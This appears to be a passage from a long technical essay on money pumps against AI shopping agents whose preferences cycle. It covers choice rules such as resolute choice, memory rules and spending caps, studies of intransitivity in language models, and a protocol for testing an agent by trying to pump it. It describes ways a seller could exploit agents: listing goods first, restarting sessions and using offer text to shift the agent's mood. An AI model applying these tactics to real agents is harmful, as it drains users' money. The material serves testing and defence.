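A sequential objective would evaluate the whole session. In the simplest version, annotators compare final outcomes, including all fees, and the goal is to find a minimax policy over complete plans. The standard pump, the pump with repeated offers and the Upfront Money Pump have the same four possible outcomes: A, B, C and A−. By the zero-weight result, a minimax plan never ends with A− in any of these pumps.

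In the standard pump, the weights of 30%, 20% and 50% translate into definite chances at each offer. The agent accepts C for A 70% of the time. If it then holds C, it accepts B 29% of the time, and if it holds B, it never accepts A−. It ends with A, B and C in the right proportions. In the Upfront Money Pump, it refuses to pay for keeping A, takes B 20% of the time, and takes C 62.5% of the time if it gets that far. (These are direct calculations from the minimax weights, and they require the agent to carry out the plan even where a majority would now prefer a swap.)

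The calculation assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming. If it doesn't, the trader's strategy becomes a third element in the objective:

max over agents of min over traders and rivals of P(the agent's final outcome beats the rival's)

Here the agent is compared with a rival that faces the same trader, so bad offers cannot explain its bad results. But if the trader keeps its plans secret, the familiar guarantee of winning at least 50% of comparisons no longer holds. Suppose C is the first offer. If it is also the last, the agent must always accept to avoid losing to a rival that does. If the rest of the standard pump follows, the agent should accept only 70% of the time. An agent that cannot tell these two traders apart does best by accepting 79% of the time, which guarantees it only 47.9% of comparisons.

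The objective must also account for money. If the payoff consisted only of fees, which the trader tried to collect and the agent tried to avoid, the agent would refuse every offer. In their work on choosing among AI agents, Ma and colleagues use a game that subtracts a cost for each option, such as the cost of running a more expensive model, from the margin in votes. A fee could enter the payoff in the same way.

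Suppose a developer decides that $1 is worth a margin of 0.25, and the agent judges each swap separately. The agent will then pay up to 80 cents to swap A for C, $1.20 to swap C for B, and $2 to swap B for A. A trader can still repeatedly collect nearly $4 each time around the cycle. Judging swaps separately limits the size of each fee but not the number of fees, so the payoff has to include the total fees for the session.

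With such preferences, a good plan may contain steps that look wrong on their own. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, study decision trees in which the agent compares plans using Fishburn's two-place function. Ordinary planning works backward from the end because each part of a best plan is best from that point on, but this principle fails here. In the pump, an agent following a best plan refuses to trade B for A−, even though a majority would accept that swap if it were the only choice.

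Randomness makes the best plan easier to compute. Gilbert and Spanjaard show that finding the best plan without it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large trees. With randomized plans, the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the tree.

*Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues) extends the approach to Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to the next situation with fixed probabilities. It treats the search for a best policy as a game and solves it with a double-oracle method, which starts with a few policies, solves the game among those, adds the policies that do best against that solution, and repeats. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) gives a version that learns from experience without knowing those probabilities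 in advance.

These methods come closest to a minimax objective for sequences of trades, but a Markov decision process has no opponent who picks offers to earn fees. A developer could treat a trader with a fixed strategy as part of the environment, train the agent against it, then train a new trader against that agent and repeat. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with a language model.

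*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) gives two standards for judging the result. The weaker is immunity to money pumps, defined as never paying a fee to return to an earlier decision position with identical choices ahead. An agent that pays to trade through the whole cycle in a session with exactly three offers could technically pass, because it has A again but no offers left. The stronger standard rules out a strategy if another available strategy does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes better. Ending with A− fails this standard, since the agent could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

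## Choice rules that block the pump while the cycle remains

The agent in the running example loses money because it judges each swap without considering what it planned or gave up earlier. Several choice rules make it consider its plans or the options it gave up, without changing its cyclic preferences. Each rule makes the agent refuse some swaps it would otherwise accept, and the rules differ mainly in which swaps they block.

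### Making a plan and keeping to it

The philosopher Ned McClennen proposed resolute choice. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute agent considers the outcomes of all the plans open to it, picks an acceptable outcome, and carries out the plan that leads to it. In the standard pump, the agent chooses once among A, B, C and A−. It won't pick A−, because A is available. If it picks C, it accepts the first swap and refuses the second, even though it prefers B to C.

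Resolute choice works only if some outcome is acceptable. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if a rational choice from the whole set is possible, and vicious if it is not. McClennen assumes that every set contains an acceptable option, so for him all cycles are benign. In a vicious cycle, a resolute agent would have no plan to adopt. A developer can avoid this problem by specifying a fallback, such as keeping the current holding.

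The agent must also stick to its plan when a preferred swap comes along. According to McClennen, it can do this because adopting a plan changes how it later evaluates its options. An agent that planned to stop at B, and has already traded twice to get there, comes to prefer B to A−. Rabinowicz considers this kind of self-control useful but not rationally required. As a compromise, he proposes "wise choice", in which the agent considers only the plans it expects to carry out.

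A plan covers only the offers the agent foresees. If the agent expects to be offered only C, it will plan to accept C and have no plan for B. A shopping agent rarely knows what sellers will offer next, so it needs a general policy instead, such as making at most one paid swap per booking.

### Whether the past should count

Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because it violates what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Under this principle, an agent that holds B and can swap it for A− should compare only those two options and ignore that it could once have kept A for free.

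Defenders of resolute choice reply that keeping to the plan leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted one. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but stops applying once the agent prefers to deviate. Deviating would then give the agent an outcome it prefers to the planned one, not the outcome it would have had without a plan.

In another version of resolute choice, the agent makes itself unable to deviate from its plan. Gustafsson objects that this changes the problem, because the original pump does not include the option of locking in a plan. Even if the agent had this option, it might cost too much. Rabinowicz, discussing a related complaint, says that a resolute person, unlike a robot, can still deviate at every step.

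Software is more like the robot. A developer can have the payment service block certain swaps before any adversary appears, and the agent then cannot make those swaps, whatever it prefers. Gustafsson's objection concerns what rational agents may do, so it does not apply to such a lock. But the lock keeps blocking those swaps even when circumstances change, for example if the hotel the agent planned to stick with closes for repairs.

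There is still some practical reason to accept separability. Suppose the agent gave up A by mistake, now holds B, and could get A back for $1. If the fee doesn't change any annotator's preference, 75% of them would want the agent to pay. Gustafsson notes that paying for something you can no longer have for free isn't necessarily irrational. An agent that refuses because it once had A for free leaves the user worse off just to keep its own choices consistent.

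### Never taking less than it turned down

The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* proposes a rule that relies on memory instead of a plan. Under this rule, an agent never chooses an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Giving something up in a trade counts as turning it down.

The rule was designed for incomplete preferences, in which the agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. The post's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If its preferences are incomplete, it may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Such an agent might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. The memory rule prevents the second swap without overriding a preference, because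 the agent has none between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

In the running example, the agent swaps A for C, which it prefers. It then refuses to swap C for B, because it has already given up A, which it prefers to B. It has paid one fee and prefers what it now holds to what it started with. Likewise, an agent that starts with B ends with A, and one that starts with C ends with B.

But here the rule overrides a preference, since the agent prefers B to C. Taken literally, the rule can also leave the agent with no permissible choice. Once the agent has refused B, it has turned down both A and B. If the adversary offers B again, the agent may not take it, because B is worse than A, and may not keep C, because C is worse than B. The post's argument that the rule never conflicts with a strict preference assumes strict preferences are transitive. For a cyclic agent, the developer has to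 add that the agent may always keep what it holds.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalizes the idea as Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent considers plans that are acceptable now, except those strictly worse than an earlier alternative. The article proves that such an agent avoids sure losses, both with and without uncertainty about events. The proofs assume Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle containing a strict preference, so they do not cover the running example. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) shows that this condition is also necessary for the underlying rule, Strong Maximality, to always permit at least one option. Strong Maximality permits none of A, B and C, because the agent strictly prefers another option to each.

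The memory rule also makes the agent's choices depend on the order of the offers. Suppose the agent holds A and a seller offers B. The agent refuses because A is better than B. If another seller then offers C, the agent must refuse that too, because C is worse than B, which it has already turned down. The agent misses a swap that 60% of annotators favour, and a seller could offer B just to block a rival's sale of C.

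A narrower rule would count only goods that the agent has owned and given up, so refusing B would not affect the later choice. This still stops the standard pump, but it does not stop the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays to keep A because it expects to take B otherwise. The full rule does stop it:

1. If the agent refuses to pay the fee, it has turned down A−. It prefers A− to B, so it must refuse B.
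2. Having turned down B, it must refuse C.
3. It therefore keeps A for free. Since it can foresee this, it has no reason to pay.

Under the narrower rule, the agent has given up nothing by the time the last offer arrives, so it would still take C. Knowing this, it would take B at the previous offer, so it pays the fee at the start. The same refusals that spoil a good trade in one market protect the agent in the other.

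One commenter on the coherence post asked whether the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. The post's author agreed that it does once the agent has turned down enough options, though this may take a very long time or never happen. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* puts limits on how far this can go. A commenter on that article objected that the agent in effect completes its preferences at the start, by picking a plan and then acting as if it had always preferred that plan.

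This would help an agent with cyclic preferences. After swapping A for C, it refuses both A and B, much like an agent that ranks C first. The drawback is that its apparent ranking depends on its history, so two users with the same model and the same tastes can end up with different goods.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

The post proposes the memory rule as part of a wider argument that the "coherence theorems" writers on AI safety often cite do not exist. These theorems supposedly prove that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility or else risk choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none.

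Under the best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. The theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to justify the axioms, but they need substantive assumptions, such as that the agent doesn't follow a memory rule.

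Some commenters thought this proved too little. One compared it to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem might not hold, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Others replied that completeness is the less realistic assumption, since comparing every pair of options takes a lot of effort. An agent that filled the gaps arbitrarily to save effort might create a cycle.

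Gustafsson replied that the rule abandons separability and is a form of resolute choice he had already criticized. He added that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify the rule, because an agent could avoid them equally well by having complete preferences. The post's author answered that the question was how advanced agents will choose, not how they rationally should, and that such agents may remember their past decisions better than people do. Whether an agent will lose money depends on how it will choose, so the author's question is the relevant one here.

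The dispute is mostly about completeness, and a strict cycle is easier to exploit than a missing preference. Suppose the most an agent will pay for a swap depends only on what it holds and what it is offered. If these maximum prices add up to more than zero around a loop, an adversary can collect almost that total each time around. This simple theorem assumes that the agent's history doesn't affect its prices. The memory rule violates that assumption, since an agent that started with C will pay to swap it for B, but one that gave up A to get C won't accept B even for free.

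### Is A after a round trip still A?

Another defence is that the agent has not returned to where it started. A after three trades may be a different outcome from A kept all along, or the agent may care about whole histories rather than what it holds at one moment. Some apparent round trips are harmless. For example, a driver who pays a garage to fit winter tyres every autumn and summer tyres every spring ends each year with the same tyres and less money, but consistently prefers winter tyres in January and summer tyres in July.

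Gustafsson replies that unless we limit how finely outcomes can be divided, every sequence of choices would count as rational, because some description of the outcomes would always remove the cycle. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

He applies this to someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This person may feel that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. That difference is legitimate, but staying at home when the alternative is Rome should then be described as "staying at home without being a coward". If the person still prefers mountaineering to that outcome, the preferences really are cyclic.

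Gustafsson does not accept that having been money-pumped makes a legitimate difference. An agent that prefers B to A− only because it could once have kept A for free is basing its preference on a sunk cost.

For a developer, whether two outcomes count as the same depends on what the user cares about. If the user doesn't mind how the agent came to hold A, then holding A after a round trip is the same outcome as holding it at the start, and the fees are a loss. Differences in timing can be ruled out by giving every option the same date. Suppose an agent holds a voucher for summer tyres in January. If it pays to swap this for a January voucher for winter tyres, then for one for all-season tyres, and finally for the original voucher, the seasons cannot explain its choices.

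### Refusals, spending caps and trade logs

A developer can also add safeguards that don't require the agent to reason about plans or outcomes. The most cautious is to have the agent refuse every swap the user did not ask for. This stops a pump built from unsolicited offers, but the user also misses any bargains among them. It also doesn't protect a user who has asked the agent to look for something better.

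A less restrictive default is to refuse a swap unless a large majority would favour it. If each annotator ranks the options consistently, the majorities in a three-option cycle cannot all exceed two thirds. An agent that requires more than two-thirds support, and can estimate that support accurately, will therefore refuse at least one swap in any such cycle. In the running example, it would still swap B for A (75%), but not A for C (60%) or C for B (65%).

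Longer cycles need a higher threshold. With n options, the weakest majority in the cycle can be as large as (n − 1)/n, which is 75% for four options and 97.5% for forty. Rabinowicz gives an example with a hundred options and a hundred criteria, in which 99 of the criteria favour each step. A threshold high enough to stop that pump would allow little trade.

A spending cap limits the loss but can leave the agent with a worse option than it started with. Suppose each swap costs $1 and the agent may spend $2 on fees. It swaps A for C and C for B, then has no budget left to swap B for A, although 75% of annotators prefer A to B. Until the cap resets, it must also refuse every worthwhile swap that carries a fee, so an adversary can use up the budget the agent needs for good trades.

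A log of past trades can have the same problem if the agent uses it only to avoid paying for something it has already owned. This rule blocks the swap from B to A−, but only after the agent has paid twice. The memory rule uses the same log to stop one step earlier. The table shows where each rule leaves an agent that starts with A, if the adversary keeps offering the next good on the circle for $1 and the fees are too small to change the agent's preferences.

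| Rule | Final holding | Fees paid | Good swaps refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps circling | $1 per offer | None |
| Spend at most $2 on fees | B | $2 | Any later swap with a fee |
| Never pay to get back an earlier holding | B | $2 | Returns after a real change of plan |
| Memory rule | C | $1 | B for C (65% in favour) |
| More than two thirds must favour the swap | A | $0 | C for A (60%), B for C (65%) |
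| Only swaps the user asked for | A | $0 | All unsolicited bargains |

Whether a swap is good depends partly on how we define "good", because a majority prefers something else to whatever the agent ends up with. The two rules that leave the agent with B are the clearest mistakes, because it has paid $2 for something most annotators consider worse than what it had.

### Agents that forget, and agents that run as copies

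These rules depend on information that a language-model agent may not have, because many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. In the first session, the agent swaps A for C. In the second, it sees only that the user holds C, so it swaps C for B. In the third, it swaps B for A−. An adversary can therefore pump the agent by starting a new conversation after each trade, even though the agent follows the memory rule in every session.

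Rabinowicz likens a person who lacks self-control over time to a married couple who share their assets but decide separately. The comparison fits a language model even better, because its sessions share nothing unless the developer arranges it.

An agent without memory, whose response depends only on what it holds and what it is offered, can avoid the pump only by reliably refusing at least one of the three swaps. Its choices between pairs then no longer form a cycle. The two-thirds threshold needs no memory because it breaks the cycle in this way. Resolute choice, the memory rule and spending caps all need a record that outlasts the session.

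Copies that run at the same time need to share that record too. Ten copies with separate $2 caps can lose $20 in total. If two copies check the log at the same moment, each may approve a swap that the other's trade should have ruled out, so the system must check the log and record the new trade in one step, before another copy can act. The payment service is a natural place to do this, since every copy that spends the user's money must go through it.

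The agent also has to identify the goods in its log correctly. If it matches them by name and a seller relists A under a new name, the agent will treat A as something new and may pay to get it back. But if it treats all hotel rooms as interchangeable, a swap made for one trip could block a sensible swap for another. Each entry should therefore record the features the user cares about, the purpose of the purchase and the price. The price matters because B at half price may be better than the A that the agent gave up.

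An existing order history can supply part of this record. It shows what the user bought and returned, which is enough for the narrower memory rule. For the full rule, which also stops the Upfront Money Pump, the record must also include offers the agent refused, and order histories usually omit those.

Finally, old entries can become misleading as the user's needs change. If they expire, the agent can be pumped again, but only slowly. With the narrower rule and three goods, the agent can take the next step around the cycle only when the entry for the good it last gave up has expired. If entries last 30 days and each swap costs $1, an adversary can collect about $12 a year. A shorter expiry lets the agent adapt sooner but raises that loss proportionally.

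## Testing a trained model for exploitable cycles

According to *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) turned language models' inconsistent choices into money pumps. They also used the models' inconsistent probability estimates to build Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. A developer still needs to know how often a particular model's choices form cycles, and whether an adversary would earn more from those cycles than from ordinary randomness.

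### Must a next-word predictor have cycles?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that an adversary can pump any language model because of the way it produces text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word. It then outputs either the likeliest word, which is called greedy selection, or a random draw from the probabilities. Suppose a prompt asks the model to choose between two of three actions, and its probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to rank them:

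| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

The rankings that put A above B have a combined probability of 60%, so a greedy model picks A over B. It also picks B over C and C over A, because the rankings that favor each of those choices also total 60%. This cycle is Condorcet's paradox, with rankings inside one model in place of voters. Asked whether it would pay a small price for the better option in each pair, the model outputs "yes" all three times.

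The argument assumes that the model's answers to different questions all reflect the same underlying probabilities, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence. It also assumes that the model stays uncertain. Goldstein expects even much larger models to be uncertain, because a good predictor of text should rarely be sure what comes next.

These assumptions make a cycle possible but not inevitable. A model can spread its probability over all six rankings and still have no cycle, although Goldstein says a cycle is guaranteed once the probability is spread over enough rankings. For example, suppose a model gives 33% to the ranking ABC, 17% to ACB, 25% to BAC, 8% to BCA, 10% to CAB and 7% to CBA. It then favours A over B (60%), B over C (66%) and A over C (75%), so a greedy model's choices form the ranking ABC.

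Goldstein also says that a model that draws its answers at random is open to a money pump whenever at least two rankings have nonzero probability. But if those rankings are A, B, C and A, C, B, the model always picks A when it can, so it never completes a cycle through all three options. It might still pay to swap B for C and later pay to swap back, but any agent with a consistent ranking and some noise would lose money this way too.

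One of several replies Goldstein considers is that the examples put each question to the model in a new conversation. Within a single conversation, the model has access to its earlier choices and can stick to them, much like a resolute chooser. Goldstein accepts that this removes the barrier in principle, but the consistent agent then lasts only as long as the conversation. A test should therefore include offers made within one session and offers spread over several.

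Another reply is that a model may have consistent internal beliefs even if its outputs are inconsistent. Some researchers have trained classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate how likely a sentence is to be true. Goldstein objects that these internal states do not work like beliefs, because the model does not combine them with desires to find the most attractive action. The dispute matters little to a seller trying to money-pump the model, because the seller deals only with its outputs.

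A model could also escape by becoming certain, or by giving up semantic coherence. Goldstein warns that this may make it worse at predicting text. For a shopping agent that seems a small price, since its user wants good purchases rather than accurate guesses about what some author would have written next. (Goldstein also sees a use for the weakness: people might pump a dangerous AI to take away its resources. It would have to keep trading with them, of course.)

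### How often models' choices form cycles

The argument doesn't settle the matter, so we have to look at what models choose. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young asked seven open-weight models which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each of these four tasks had 50 items, and the researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, in both display orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

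The researchers then used strong stochastic transitivity to test whether one ranking plus noise could explain the answers. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shares fell short of this condition by more than they did in simulated data. The excess remained when they analyzed one wording and one display order at a time. It ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car.

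Some of these failures are preference cycles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But shares can fail the strong condition without forming a cycle, so the test does not show how many of the models an adversary could money-pump.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used a test that comes closer to that question. They showed five models pairs of sentences, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. In one sentence, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, an ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. Six groups of seven sentences, each shown in both display orders, gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. With reasoning switched off, the researchers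 recorded the probability the model gave to each option as the first word of its reply, rather than sampling answers repeatedly.

In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the model's more likely choices formed a single ranking. The other 24 sets each contained at least one cycle. Coin flips would produce a ranking of seven options only 0.24% of the time, so the models' choices were much more consistent than chance. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets (13%), and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Most of these models were therefore about as uncertain as Goldstein's argument requires.

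Reversing the display order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group, Grok rated physical harm the worst violation in one order and the second-least bad in the other. These comparisons involved moral wrongs rather than goods, but a seller who writes the offers also chooses which option comes first. If a shopping agent leans towards the first option, the seller can list the new good first every time and collect fees even if the agent's preferences contain no cycle.

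*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests for a simpler kind of cycle. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. If it prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, its preferences are cyclic. The researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome ordered from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes.

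Across 16 model configurations, the models picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 97% of the time on average. When a ladder's outcome is compared with an unrelated one, the share of choices for the ladder's outcome should never fall as that outcome improves. This held in only 59.5% of cases on average, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%.

The other 40% do not necessarily contain cycles. A dip in the share from 90% to 85% fails the test, although the model still prefers both versions to the unrelated outcome. A majority cycle requires the share to drop from above half to below half. The test can also be too lenient, because a share that never changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, but its average shares were also notably flat from the worst version to the best.

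### Does a mixture of rankings explain the cycles?

Chawla and colleagues think the cycles arise because a model switches between several consistent rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own noise, and found that it usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. Some of the switching looks more like confusion than a conflict of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 41st. Two of its other rankings, which together accounted for 41% of its answers, placed Denver third.

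Wasson and colleagues disagree, finding that only 13 of their 60 choice sets (22%) could have come from any mixture of rankings, while 36 fit a single ranking. The single-ranking test depends only on which option is more likely to be chosen in each pair, whereas the mixture test uses the exact probabilities. A model's choices, like human votes, can therefore pass the single-ranking test and fail the mixture test, even though a single ranking is the simplest mixture.

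The studies also treat their data differently. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over wordings and display orders. If a model follows one ranking when an item comes first and another when it comes second, the pooled answers are a mixture of rankings even though the model never mixes them within a prompt. This effect can be strong. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 choice sets, four of the five models passed the mixture test, including Gemini, which had failed it on all 12 sets separately. Averaging can create a fit in this way, but if every set already fits, the average must fit too, because an average of mixtures is a mixture. Chawla and colleagues' checks on fixed wordings and orders test whether the answers are intransitive, not whether a mixture explains them.

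Chawla and colleagues also require only that a mixture of rankings predict better than a single ranking, while Wasson and colleagues require it to match the probabilities exactly. Both findings can therefore be true. Switching between rankings explains part of the inconsistency, and display order and wording probably explain much of what Chawla and colleagues count as switching.

The remedy depends on the cause of the cycle. If the cause is display order, the developer can have the agent consider each offer in both orders and refuse unless it accepts both times. Developers often try to make models more reliable by sampling several answers and keeping the most frequent one, but this would increase the losses of an agent that switches between rankings at random. In the running example, an agent that accepts swaps in proportion to the votes pays 0.66 fees per offer. With enough samples, it would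 always make the majority's choice and pay the full fee on every offer.

### Is preference training the cause?

Comparing models before and after fine-tuning could help answer this. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choices between simple gambles, such as a 7-in-24 chance of $5 and an 8-in-24 chance of $4.75. Five were base models, trained only to predict text. The other five were their chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and follow instructions.

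The researchers used five sets of gambles and six ways of writing the odds and prizes, and checked each combination against weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition. Only 11 of the 600 tests showed substantial evidence of a violation, all of them involving chat or instruct versions.

Each base model has the same size and early training as its chat version, so the pattern is a reason to suspect something in the later training. The preference comparisons may not be the cause, because the later training also included worked examples of good answers, and the chat versions received their prompts in a different format. No one knows whether the comparisons Meta used contained cycles. Song and colleagues offer fine-tuning only as a hypothesis.

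Seven of the 11 violations came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from one format, in which the prompt gave the odds as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign. Only one violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that matters for money pumps. The other ten violated the mixture condition. A model that chooses at random satisfies that condition, because if every share is 50%, the sum that must not exceed 1 is only 0.5. A model has to be fairly decisive to fail, so base models may have passed because they had no clear preferences.

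The results of Ajayi and colleagues point the other way. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%, the lowest of all 16 configurations, while the further-trained version without reasoning scored 79.5%. This comparison is also flawed, because the researchers scored the base model by its exact probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. On a less strict measure of how close the shares come to a steadily rising curve, the base model had the second-best score.

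Neither study shows whether preference training causes cycles. To test this, researchers could train copies of one base model on two sets of comparisons, identical except that one contains a deliberate cycle among certain goods. If only the copies trained on the cycle made cyclic choices, the data would be the cause. Tests with goods that did not appear in training would show whether the cyclic choices extend to them.

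### What reasoning changes

Many current agents reason before they answer, but most of the tests so far did not allow this. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models against four axioms of expected-utility theory, including transitivity. Models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. But the headline score combines all four axioms, so it does not show how much transitivity improved.

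One likely reason is that reasoning lets a model calculate. When Qwen3-4B reasoned about whether to take a sure payment or a gamble, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's expected value became higher. A model that calculates one number for each option and picks the higher one cannot have a preference cycle. Calculation may also explain why Buchanan and Foster found almost perfectly transitive choices between financial assets. Reasoning would help less with choices that have no accepted formula.

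The ladder results fit this explanation fairly well. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's score rose from 56% to 90% on questions about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on questions about religion. The overall scores show that reasoning usually helped, though not always:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
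| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with reasoning, and the full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini in both modes. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model or one that reasons is safe. An agent that looks ahead may also avoid the standard pump but still be exploited by the Upfront Money Pump.

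Tak and colleagues also used prompts to make reasoning models act out an emotion, which slightly lowered their compliance with the axioms and sometimes changed their preferences drastically. When acting fearful, Qwen3 almost never gambled, but when acting angry, it gambled even when the sure payment was worth more. If a seller's messages could have the same effect, two goods would be enough for a money pump. The seller would make the agent act fearful so that it paid to swap a gamble for a sure payment, then make it act angry so that it paid to swap back. It would be worth testing whether text inside an offer can change preferences as the direct instructions did.

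### A test protocol

To test an agent thoroughly, evaluators first survey its choices for possible cycles and then try to profit from them. In both parts, the agent should have the same instructions, tools, reasoning setting and sampling temperature that it will have with users. Temperature controls how random the answers are, and at zero, repeated answers to one prompt are nearly identical, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would behave at a higher temperature.

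The survey should use goods that the agent can hold and exchange, such as 20 hotel bookings for the same dates, which form 190 pairs. Asking about each pair in both display orders and four wordings, ten times each and always in a new session, requires 15,200 answers. Ajayi and colleagues' design requires about 420,000 for a single model. At least two of the wordings should describe a trade, because an agent that ranks goods consistently may not follow that ranking when it is offered trades. The tester should also count refusals to choose, because an agent that declines to answer an offer keeps what it has. Chawla and colleagues discarded answers that named neither option, which makes sense when the aim is to recover a ranking.

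The search for cycles should treat each wording and display order separately, because averaging across them can create or hide a cycle. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the shares for A over B, B over C and A over C are 90%, 60% and 90% in one condition, and 20%, 90% and 0% in another. The first set fits the ranking A, B, C, and the second fits B, C, A. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a cycle.

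If every pair of goods has a clear majority, the tester only needs to search groups of three, because any longer cycle contains three goods that form a cycle themselves. Twenty goods make 1,140 groups of three, and about 285 of them would look cyclic if the agent answered at random. The tester should therefore rank the cycles by their narrowest majority, collect new answers for perhaps the top ten, and apply the same statistical tests as for human votes. Many of the majorities will shrink in the new answers, because groups that looked cyclic partly by luck were more likely to be picked.

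For each swap in a confirmed cycle, the tester next raises the fee until the agent usually refuses, then sets a single fee well below the lowest of these limits. The tester should also directly offer the agent the option of paying the fee to keep what it has. If the agent often accepts, it is ignoring fees, and its later losses will be little evidence about cycles.

The trades should use new goods that pose the same trade-offs. If the cycle involved a small central room, a larger one further out and a cheap one near the airport, the tester would write three similar bookings with different names and numbers. A cycle that comes from how the agent weighs size, location and price should carry over to the new bookings, but one that depends on a particular hotel's name will not. An adversary selling that hotel could still exploit the name-dependent cycle.

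The agent needs a balance in a test account and must pay with its usual payment tool, so that the test measures actual payments rather than verbal agreement to swaps. A simple program can play the adversary by offering the next good on the circle for the fee and repeating any offer the agent refuses. It should make a few hundred offers in each direction around the circle, once in a single conversation and once in separate sessions for each offer that show the agent only what it currently holds. An agent that reasons should also face the pumps that announce their offers in advance.

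To interpret the losses, the tester needs a noise baseline from simulated transitive agents. For three goods, some limits also hold whatever the agent's exact preferences are:

| If the agent's choices come from | It pays at most, in fees per offer |
|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry score per good | 0.50 |
| Any mixture of consistent rankings | 0.67 |
| Any choices whose majorities form a ranking | 0.75 |

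The second limit follows from the 200% rule for consistent rankings. If the agent's chances of accepting the three swaps add up to at most 200%, a full circle takes at least 4.5 offers on average, and the agent pays three fees. The third limit holds because at least one swap must go against the agent's ranking, and the agent accepts that swap at most half the time. A circle then takes at least 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 offers on average. All three limits assume that the fee is too small to affect the agent's choices, that the agent makes each decision independently, and that its choice between two goods doesn't depend on which one it holds.

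An agent that pays more than 0.75 fees per offer in the long run therefore has either cyclic majorities or a habit of accepting offers. Reversing the direction of the offers will usually distinguish the two. A difference in fees between the directions does not alone prove a cycle, because an agent with Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 has no cycle but pays 0.27 fees per offer in one direction and 0.35 in the other. The simulated agents must also receive offers in both directions.

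A result counts as positive if the agent loses more on fresh goods than 99% of the simulated transitive agents, loses no more than they do when the trades run in the opposite direction, and refuses to pay the fee for nothing. If this happens only when each offer starts a new session, the cycle is real and the agent's memory protects it. If it happens only within one conversation, the earlier messages are probably influencing the agent, and the tester should check for that before attributing the losses to its preferences.

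Several errors can produce a false positive:

| Error | Why it looks like a money pump | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tends to say yes | It pays for every swap | Reverse the direction of the offers |
| The agent overlooks fees | It pays to get back what it had | Offer the fee alone |
| The agent favours the first option listed | It takes whatever the seller lists first | Repeat the trades with the display order reversed |
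| The tester searched many groups | Some look cyclic by chance | Collect new answers |
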